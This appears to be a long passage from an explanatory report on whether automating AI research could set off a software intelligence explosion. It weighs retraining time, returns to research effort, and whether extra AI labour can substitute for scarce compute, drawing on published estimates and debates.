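The second row of the table converts GPT-4's whole development budget of $127 million into 385 person-years, or about 770,000 hours at $165 an hour. Only $37 million of that budget paid for OpenAI's staff. The other $90 million covered the use of hardware, and spending on hardware doesn't add researchers to the team.

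Some of that money paid people at chip companies, but the price of a chip is a poor measure of their work. *Report on Frontier Model Training* cites reports that Nvidia charged about five times what its chips cost to make. The A100, the chip that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4, cost about $15,000, or 91 hours of expert pay. If the reported ratio holds for the A100, it cost about $3,000 to make, or 18 hours of expert pay. Nvidia's best gaming chip had more processing power and sold for $1,599. The A100's far better memory and faster connections to other chips explain much of the price difference, but scarcity and a lack of competition may explain some of it.

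If competition halved the price of chips, this method would show a large fall in the labour needed for a model, even though nobody's work had changed. The result also depends on whose pay one uses. At $100 an hour, the same budget would come to 635 person-years.

### Which number to use

A forecast of when the next model will be ready depends on what its developer still needs and how long each item will take to supply. These items include chip time, the training run itself, and research labour, for which the staff count is the best guide. If they can all proceed at once, the total time is that of the slowest, but the times add up for any that must wait for another.

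The typing time of the old text drops out, and so does the purchase price of chips that the developer already owns.

### Do large resources rule out rapid self-improvement?

The resource counts suggest an obvious objection to the idea, often called "foom", that AI will improve itself from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or even hours. If every new model takes thousands of chips and months of training, an AI system can't rewrite itself overnight.

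*FOOM seems unlikely in the current LLM training paradigm*, a LessWrong post from the time of GPT-4, makes this argument in its simplest form. Even if a model designed a better architecture, a new model would still have to be trained from scratch with it, which takes a long time and is hard to hide. The post concludes that the need to retrain limits the speed of self-improvement, so many generations of improvement in under 24 hours are unlikely. A comment on the post suggests that self-improvement might take weeks instead of minutes.

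This is a sound argument against the most extreme scenario, but it rules out very little else. If training takes three months, a developer can train at most four successive generations a year, but the argument doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last.

snewman's post makes a broader case, based on money and compute as well as time. When AI can do half of the tasks in AI research, the effect is roughly to double the number of researchers, and at 90% it is like having ten times as many. But staff are only about 18% of the cost of a leading model, by an estimate from *Report on Frontier Model Training*, so replacing them with cheap AI frees at most 18% of the budget. A hundred times as many researchers would have more ideas, but they would have to share the same chips to test them. snewman could imagine progress doubling in speed for several years, or AI labour only just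 keeping the existing pace going as the work became harder.

The 18% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It measures how much money a company would save by doing without its staff, not how much faster the company would move with a hundred times as many staff, who could make better use of the same compute budget. The shortage of chips for experiments is the stronger part of the argument.

A commenter who worked at OpenAI accepted that limited compute would hold research back, but still expected it to go 10 to 1,000 times as fast. The commenter imagined giving each colleague an equally capable AI system that worked 100 times as fast, and guessed that their current projects would move about ten times as fast. This is one person's intuition, though it allows for a large loss to bottlenecks.

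By the end of the discussion, the two sides were closer than the post's title suggests. snewman claimed only that an explosion is not inevitable. Davidson, whose model commenters cited against the post, gave about a 65% chance that better software alone would lead to faster and faster progress, so he did not consider it inevitable either.

### What if every generation needs a new training run?

Retraining is the easiest part of the objection to quantify. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from training runs of about three months and gaps of one to two years between frontier models. Suppose the gap is 18 months, with 15 months of research followed by three months of training. If AI labour makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks to 4.5 months. With unlimited AI labour, the cycle would still take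 three months, so development could be at most six times as fast.

Forethought answers that a developer can also shorten the training run. When researchers find a method that needs half as much compute, the developer usually uses the saving to train a better model. It could instead train an equally good model in half the time.

Shortening training this way slows the acceleration, because the same efficiency gain can't both speed up research and shorten training. Forethought's middle guess is that, once AI does all the research, the efficiency of AI software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well takes a sixth doubling. Progress still speeds up, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer to reach. The effect is much larger if progress would otherwise have accelerated very quickly. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to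 double the pace, the need to retrain would raise this to two.

Those figures assume that developers shorten their training runs gradually as AI takes over the research. Forethought also modelled a sudden change, in which a company automates its research while training runs are still long. The company divides its compute equally between searching for better algorithms and retraining models. The table shows how many months pass before the model's equations give infinite capability. Real progress would meet some limit before then, so comparing the columns is more useful than relying on the exact number of months.

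| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In this scenario, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. If training runs still take about three months when the research is automated, Forethought thinks the whole process is unlikely to finish in under ten months. The delay would matter a great deal to anyone trying to respond, but it wouldn't stop the acceleration.

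Forethought describes this work as a rough research note. A weak point is its assumption that a job with half as much arithmetic takes half as long on the same chips. *Report on Frontier Model Training* warns that simple ways of spreading a model across many chips run into bottlenecks at large scale. If developers can't keep all their chips busy on shorter runs, the delay would be longer than the table shows.

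The calculation also assumes that AI can do all the research from the start and that progress would accelerate if retraining were instant. It answers the retraining objection but does not show that either assumption will hold.

### When the argument works, and when it fails

The resource argument is strongest when each improvement needs something physical that doesn't exist yet. If the next model needs ten times as many chips, its developer has to wait for factories, power and data centres, however many AI researchers it has. Better chip designs help only slowly because, as snewman pointed out in reply to a commenter, they affect only chips made afterwards, whereas a company can put an improved model on all its existing chips immediately.

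Missing data can have the same effect. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argues that a model trained on human writing learns to imitate human writers very well but has no superhuman writing to learn from. Producing such writing could be slow. snewman likewise expected self-improvement to have little effect until models no longer depended on human data. This obstacle is now smaller in fields where a program can check the answers.

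The argument fails when the only missing input is labour that AI can supply. Several replies to the first post point out that developers can improve the software around a model, such as the tools it uses and the way it plans, without retraining the model. One commenter also predicted that developers would train existing language models further by having them write and run whole programs, which has since become standard practice. OpenAI reportedly built a series of models on GPT-4o, which suggests that the post's premise, that real progress needs a new model from scratch, was too strong.

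Release dates fit this too. Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a much more powerful version of Codex, its coding model, less than two months after the version of 18 December 2025. Earlier gaps were often six months or a year. Two months is shorter than a typical frontier training run. However, OpenAI may have worked on both versions at once, and frequent releases may each bring a smaller improvement.

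Another reply calls retraining a one-time burden, because an AI system that is better than people at AI design could design a successor that is easier to improve. The reply doesn't explain how, and a commenter objected that evolution has never found a way to greatly reduce the time a human mind takes to develop. But the first new design would only have to shorten the next training run, as in Forethought's calculation.

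Large resources can even make rapid progress more likely, because the chips used to train models can also run them as AI researchers once they are good enough. snewman suggested treating rising spending on chips as a sign that better software isn't enough on its own. That is a weak test because software that gets more out of each chip also gives companies a reason to buy more chips.

Research that needs no new data centre but a lot of time on existing chips is the hardest case for both sides. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this need for compute one of the strongest objections to self-accelerating software progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, considered long training runs and compute-intensive experiments, and concluded that possible workarounds could still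 allow a runaway feedback loop. Whether those workarounds would suffice depends on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says experts disagree wildly about how much AI progress would speed up.

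## Does twice the research effort bring twice the progress?

A company that doubled its research staff might not improve its models twice as fast, even with plenty of chips. Some of the new researchers would duplicate each other's work, and every improvement they found would leave fewer easy ones for later. Economists have a standard equation for these two effects, and much of the debate about whether AI could speed up its own development depends on one ratio in that equation.

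### The equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review ways of fitting it to data and apply it to software. If A is software efficiency and L is research effort, the equation is:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A doubles when developers can get the same performance from half the computing. L could be the number of full-time researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

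The exponent λ describes how well research can be divided between people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as the technology improves. If β is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast once A has doubled. If β is 0, ideas stay equally easy to find, and if β is negative, they become easier to find.

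Suppose that research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so L^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β. This means that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, which gives the ratio:

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

Economists measure the returns to research effort with r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling all the research done so far makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

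### Why the threshold is 1

At present, research effort grows because companies hire people and buy computers. If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort would grow because the software improved. Each doubling of efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L would be proportional to A. The equation then becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

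Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β (that is, if r is above 1), and slows down if λ is smaller.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. How long the next doubling takes depends on how many papers it needs. The table shows the first three doublings, with one, two and then four AI researchers.

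| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, but in the bottom row the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so progress speeds up. If that pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits, though they do not know how far away those limits are.

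Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. If r is 0.7 and software efficiency takes a month to double the first time, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software would be about 30 times as efficient after ten months.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. It found that effort had risen substantially while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. In its best-known example, doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

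This is strong evidence that β is above zero for chips, but it does not mean that r is below 1. Chip density has doubled about every two years, or 20 times in 40 years. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings, and dividing 20 by 4.2 gives an r of nearly 5. Eth and Davidson cite a similar estimate for the chips used in AI, whose cost per unit of computing halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending between 2006 and 2022.

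A better chip does not produce more chip engineers, so chip progress did not keep accelerating. A high r leads to acceleration only when the product can do the research that improves it.

For the US economy as a whole, r is much lower. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives about 0.32 if λ is 1.

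Erdil and colleagues reanalysed these data and found them much less informative than they look. Researcher numbers and productivity both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. This makes 67 years of data about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three independent observations would be. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference.

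A more likely explanation is that the data cover the wrong researchers. Bloom and colleagues knew about this problem and left out cases where they could not solve it. For example, they had a good record of the falling price of artificial light, but electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and they could not work out whose research to include.

AI has the same difficulty and a much shorter history.

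### The case for r above 1

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r for several kinds of software in March 2025, mostly from Epoch AI's research.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
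| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of the specific fields, but their estimate for it has a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general is the weakest, and they advise treating it with particular caution. They divide a 28% annual improvement in the typical algorithm by 7% annual growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, although most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm.

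Chess has unusually detailed data because the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test it often and publish its rating. Erdil and colleagues converted these ratings into efficiency, counting a gain of 100 points as a doubling because doubling the hardware's speed would raise the rating by about that much. Even with this much data, they estimated an r below 1.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates upwards. Most of the data cover the efficiency of training and leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning and the software around a model. Including these could as much as double r, and new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess was that r is between 1 and 4.

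They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed amount of hardware, because past researchers had ever more computers to experiment on. They based this reduction on judgement rather than calculation. The new range extends proportionally as far below 1 as above it, so on its own it gives little reason to expect either acceleration or slowdown.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The range for reinforcement learning is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71.

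*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast progress could accelerate at these values if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

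That result depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other far more than they duplicated each other's work. Erdil and colleagues explain that data showing steady growth can be used to estimate r but not the separate values of λ and β. If both values were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

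### How much of the credit belongs to compute?

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not rely on counting papers. They looked at OpenAI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 2025, and treated research effort as a combination of compute, K, and labour, L:

research effort = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

The exponents are based on their guess that AI companies spend 59% to 75% of their research money on compute and the rest on researchers. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match its contribution at the margin. They used the following annual growth rates, in natural logarithms:

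- OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a rate of 1.3, or about 3.7-fold a year.
- Its staff grew at 0.85, or about 2.3-fold a year.
- The efficiency of training language models grew at 1.1, or about threefold a year. This figure is for the whole field.

The calculation takes three steps:

- Research effort grew at (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15.
- The returns to that combined effort are 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96.
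- If compute stops growing, only labour can add to research effort, and labour has an exponent of one third. The returns to labour alone are therefore 0.96 ÷ 3 = 0.32.

If staff had received all the credit, the result would have been 1.1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.29. The same company's growth can therefore imply that progress would accelerate or quickly fade, depending on how much credit goes to compute.

Ho and Whitfill apply the same threefold cut to their estimates from published papers, which lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Even the top of the range for language models drops to 1.07, barely above the threshold. The same cut would lower Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 to 0.3 to 1.3, somewhat below their own adjusted range.

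The guess about spending shares has a limited effect on the result. The one-third weight for labour is within the 25% to 47% estimated for Anthropic's staff share, and using 47% instead would raise the returns to labour to only 0.47.

The growth of efficiency matters more. For labour's returns to reach 1, efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold a year instead of threefold. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold annual fall in the price of a given test score would give returns of 0.74, and their 75-fold fall for newly reached scores would give 1.25. Both price declines overstate efficiency growth because they include the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profits, but a different measure of progress could still raise the estimate above 1.

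The formula also assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, which is how easily labour can replace compute. In it, eight times as many researchers using the same chips do twice as much research. If labour could replace compute more easily, the cut would be smaller. If each experiment needed a fixed amount of compute, extra researchers could eventually add nothing, however high r was.

Of the two figures from OpenAI's growth, 0.32 is a better guide than 1.29 to what would happen at fixed compute. The higher figure attributes none of the progress to the 3.7-fold annual growth in compute spending, which would stop if compute were fixed.

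### Problems with the data

Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, think the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. They do not apply the threefold cut because they treat a shortage of compute as a separate and unsettled question. They also list several reasons why the true value of r could differ from the estimates.

Nobody has a good count of the researchers whose work improves AI. Counting only authors who publish on language models leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose work is also useful. For example, many language models use "residual connections", which pass information past a layer of the network, and the idea owes much to computer vision research. Counting every author in computer vision would include the researchers who contributed to that idea, but also many whose work has nothing to do with language models.

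Conversely, a company's staff list leaves out academics whose ideas the company uses, which probably makes r look too low. New and narrow groups tend to grow faster than the wider field, and for the same amount of progress, a faster-growing workforce means less progress per doubling of effort. If the relevant workforce had grown 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, the estimate of r that attributes all progress to staff would rise from 1.29 to 2.7.

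The rapid growth of compute biases the estimates the other way. Some software improvements are only useful at large scale. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small gains when they train with little. Part of the measured software progress may therefore have been possible only because compute was growing. If compute were fixed, new hardware would no longer help make new ideas worthwhile, so the difficulty of finding improvements might rise faster than it did in the past.

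Applying the equation to millions of AI researchers is also risky. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, and it sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Taken literally, it predicts that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others.

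*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a more pessimistic rule. A growing AI workforce might do the research that is easiest to divide first, so each additional researcher would be less useful than the last. One way to model this is to make the growth rate proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 would then make progress only 1.7 times as fast, compared with 10 times if λ were 0.5. Both rules could give similar results over a period when the workforce only doubled, so past growth is a poor test of which one would apply.

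### More researchers or better ones?

All these estimates measure efficiency, but developers care at least as much about capability, meaning what a model can do. The difference affects how software progress feeds back into research. Making a model cheaper to run lets a company run more AI researchers, while making training more efficient can give it better ones. Most estimates of r use training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many extra researchers a gain in training efficiency is equivalent to.

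Treating better researchers as equivalent to more researchers can give absurd results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks that all have to be done, and gives efficiency and capability separate returns. Efficiency determines how much work the chips can do on tasks that AI has mastered, and capability determines how many tasks it has mastered. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the company ends up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, while if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

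Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07. The 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52.

The estimate for capability starts from tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Since 2023, the length of task that the best models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling in task length lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% figure is questionable because it comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, and real AI research may have a different mix of short and long tasks.

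Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both returns exceed 1, whereas knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

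The calculation includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute they would need for experiments. Giving experiments the same weight as Ho and Whitfill do would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.27.

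## Can more labour make up for scarce compute?

The harder it is to replace compute with labour, the more a shortage of compute lowers the returns to research. Researchers need compute because they can rarely tell by thinking alone which ideas will work. Microsoft AI, for instance, had to train both its old network design and a promising new one to learn that the old one was faster. A researcher on Google's Gemini models, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, guessed that ten times as much compute would make the programme about five times as fast.

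Extra researchers can also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models, and stopping runs as soon as they look likely to fail. A large AI workforce could keep speeding up research on a fixed number of chips if there were no limit to these savings, but most of it would be waiting for results if the savings soon ran out.

### Adding researchers but no chips

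Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

- R is research output.
- K is experiment compute and L is labour. All three are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1.
- α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. At the start, 1% more compute adds α% to research output.
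- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker.
- ρ restates σ in the form the formula needs.

If σ is above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes, and a company can raise output without limit by adding only one of them. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits how far adding the other can raise output. At exactly 1, the function becomes the one Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, in which extra labour always helps, but by less than extra labour and compute together.

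Take equal weights and a σ of about 0.71, which makes ρ equal to −0.4. With ten times the labour and the same compute,

R = [0.5 + 0.5 × 10^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) ≈ 2.4

As L grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and leaves 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Even an unlimited number of researchers could therefore do at most about 5.7 times as much research as today.

The table shows how much this depends on σ. It keeps compute fixed and the weights equal.

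| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

The last four rows are close together with ten times the labour, but differ by a factor of more than 50 with 100,000 times. A company that had only just begun to automate its research would find it hard to tell which row applied to it, because the rows differ so little at that early stage.

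Under the same function, with a σ of 0.71, a company that lost half its experiment compute would need 2.6 times as many researchers to keep up its output. If it lost three quarters, it would need 29 times as many. With less than about 18% of its original compute, no number of researchers would be enough.

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. If that weight is two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the ceiling at a σ of 0.71 falls from 5.7 to 2.8.

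### Evidence from four companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies' choices. It covers OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024).

The method follows from the definition of σ. Suppose that researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by doubling their compute per employee, σ is 1, and if they increase it sixfold, σ is about 2.6. The method works only if companies choose the cheapest mix of labour and compute.

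Most of the data required some guesswork:

- For labour, they used total headcounts from the business database PitchBook, which include staff who do no research.
- For training compute, they added up Epoch AI's estimates for each company's notable models in each year.
- For experiment compute, they took one third of training compute in every case, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.
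- For pay, they used financial statements from DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.
- For the price of compute, they used the rental price per FLOP of the chips each company was probably using.

They analysed these data in two ways and got opposite answers. The simple analysis uses experiment compute itself as the input. Compute became far cheaper relative to pay over the period, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

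The other version replaces compute with the number of "frontier experiments" a company can run:

frontier experiments = x × experiment compute ÷ training compute

Here x describes how well researchers can learn from small tests. If they can learn what they need from a test that uses a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run, x is 1,000. The formula assumes that useful experiments have to grow in step with frontier models, so one big enough for GPT-3 would be too small for GPT-4. Under this assumption, the cost of an experiment rose faster than the cost of a researcher, and companies kept paying for experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

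Whether a software intelligence explosion is possible depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion depends on whether r is above 1. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find over time, in which case human researchers could cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

#### How much weight can these estimates bear?

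The gap between the two versions remained in most of the checks, including one that used only DeepMind, which has the best pay data. But one change to how compute prices were calculated lowered the simple version's σ to 0.89, which is slightly on the side of complements. The frontier version's standard error is 0.42 after allowing for guesswork in the data, so its results are also consistent with a less extreme σ, such as 0.7.

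A more serious problem is the assumption that experiment compute is always a third of training compute, which keeps the number of frontier experiments in the data constant. If researchers and experiments had to go together in fixed proportions, the companies would then have had no reason to hire more people, yet OpenAI's staff more than doubled every year after it released ChatGPT.

One reader of an early version pointed out that the method put the cost of OpenAI's experiments in 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The reply was that σ would not change if the estimates were off by the same proportion every year. That is true, but nobody knows whether they were.

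Another commenter doubted that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. They guessed that Anthropic would progress 1.5 times as fast with twice as many researchers, but only 1.18 times as fast with twice as many chips. If so, Anthropic should spend far more on researchers than on compute, but it does the opposite. This may be because hiring and training people quickly adds costs beyond their pay, or because companies get compute through partnerships at unusual prices. The guess is also doubtful. At 1.18 times per doubling, ten times the compute would make research only 1.7 times as fast, while the Gemini researcher expected five times.

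The objection that most affects the conclusion is that better software increases experiments as well as research labour. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so a low σ need not stop the acceleration. Whitfill accepted this for the simple version. In the frontier version, the gain in experiments cancels out as long as the company also uses the better algorithm to make its frontier models more capable. The company could instead hold the capability of its test models fixed for a while, so that each test needs less compute.

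### The argument from manufacturing

The dispute began before there were any estimates for AI companies. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued that research needs data from experiments as well as thought. It pointed out that AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress of any software field, each three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but does not show how much progress researchers could make without them.

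Epoch AI used a study of US factories that estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labour and capital such as machinery. It argued that with a σ this low, a software-driven acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

The article does not show the calculation, but the production function gives a similar result. Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. Progress then accelerates only while the product of r and the percentage that 1% more labour adds to research output is above 1. With equal weights and a σ of 0.71, that percentage starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.28 once the workforce has grown tenfold. Progress would therefore not accelerate with an r below 2. Even with an r of 3.5, near the top of Eth and Davidson's range, acceleration would end after efficiency had improved about tenfold. These results assume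 that better software does not reduce the compute that experiments need.

Epoch AI also noted that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much research work without dramatic acceleration. It acknowledged that all this evidence was low quality and could not rule out a σ of 1 or more, but still considered a software-driven explosion unlikely by default.

In his reply for Forethought, Tom Davidson argued that evidence from factories cannot show how severely a shortage of compute would limit AI research. Economists' estimates from different industries imply that the shortage would cap AI research at somewhere between about 2 and 100 times its present pace. These estimates typically rest on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. A formula that fits a twofold change may fail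 completely for a change that large.

Most of these estimates also cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't make good use of them at first, but over the years it can change how it makes things. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, and a σ of 1 fits long-run economic growth well. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could rewrite their own software that quickly, but they would still need time to learn which new ways of working produced better research.

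The economic data also provide little evidence about the effect of better workers. An AI workforce could become more skilled and think faster, as well as grow larger. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. That would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 in the worked case, but the survey was tiny and asked respondents to imagine a company none of them had seen.

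Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts any below 30, based on conversations with researchers about how they would use abundant labour. Some of their methods, such as testing an idea on a much smaller version of the product, have no close equivalent in a factory. He also argues that AI can improve in many ways, such as through better experiments or better software around the model, and that an explosion requires only one of them to avoid the bottleneck.

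Some of those routes offer only limited gains, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that gets half the possible performance out of a chip, which AI could make at most twice as fast. Similarly, if two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Progress may therefore be fast at first, as AI improves the parts of research that are easiest to check, and then slow down once the other parts use most of the compute.

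Davidson's best guess is a σ between 0.83 and 1. In that range, scarce compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but might stop it later. He gave a 10–40% chance that better software alone would raise effective training compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software) 100,000-fold in less than a year.

Neither side has much direct evidence. Tadepalli notes that even models built specifically to study AI usually use an elasticity between different tasks of 0.5 to 0.67, based partly on estimates for labour and capital in the whole economy. The manufacturing estimate is a reasonable starting point in the absence of other information about AI research, but it is too weak to support a ceiling as precise as 5.7.

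### Do researchers need frontier-scale experiments?

The history of AI is better evidence against a low σ. A commenter on Davidson's article pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour for frontier research had grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, the scarcer one should have become almost the only limit on progress.

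With a low σ, the production function has strange implications for the past. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight today, σ is 0.71, and labour has grown by 3.5 orders of magnitude. Thirteen years ago, there would have been about 30,000 times as much labour per unit of compute as there is now, and doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%. The commenter found it hard to believe that extra researchers helped so little at the time. A low σ also implies that companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, but they did not.

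Davidson called this a compelling argument against the simple version of the model, and it made him more confident that σ is above 0.83. But he thought the argument was much weaker if the scarce input is frontier-scale experiments. Training runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of such experiments a company can run has not risen by eight orders of magnitude and may have fallen slightly.

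That fall is also some evidence against the frontier version, because software progress did not slow down. The growing number of researchers may have made up for the fall, but that would mean labour can replace frontier experiments to some extent.

The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think a tenth as fast and are no better than OpenAI's average employee. Such a company would surely progress much more slowly, and it would be a strange coincidence if extra speed and skill stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson replied that a defender of the frontier version could say that the slow company could not keep all its chips busy, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more. But he found this defence implausible, because more compute would probably help the slow company too. He called the example probably the strongest argument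 against the frontier version, though not a devastating one. Real companies want more chips and compete hard for good researchers, so neither input is useless at the moment, but this does not show how quickly one would become useless if the other grew a thousandfold.

Whether more labour can make up for scarce compute therefore depends mainly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Developers already rely on them heavily, but gains in small models often shrink in large ones, so an AI workforce limited to small tests might produce many ideas that fail at full scale. Better theories of how results change with scale would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's formula, and developing them mostly requires labour.

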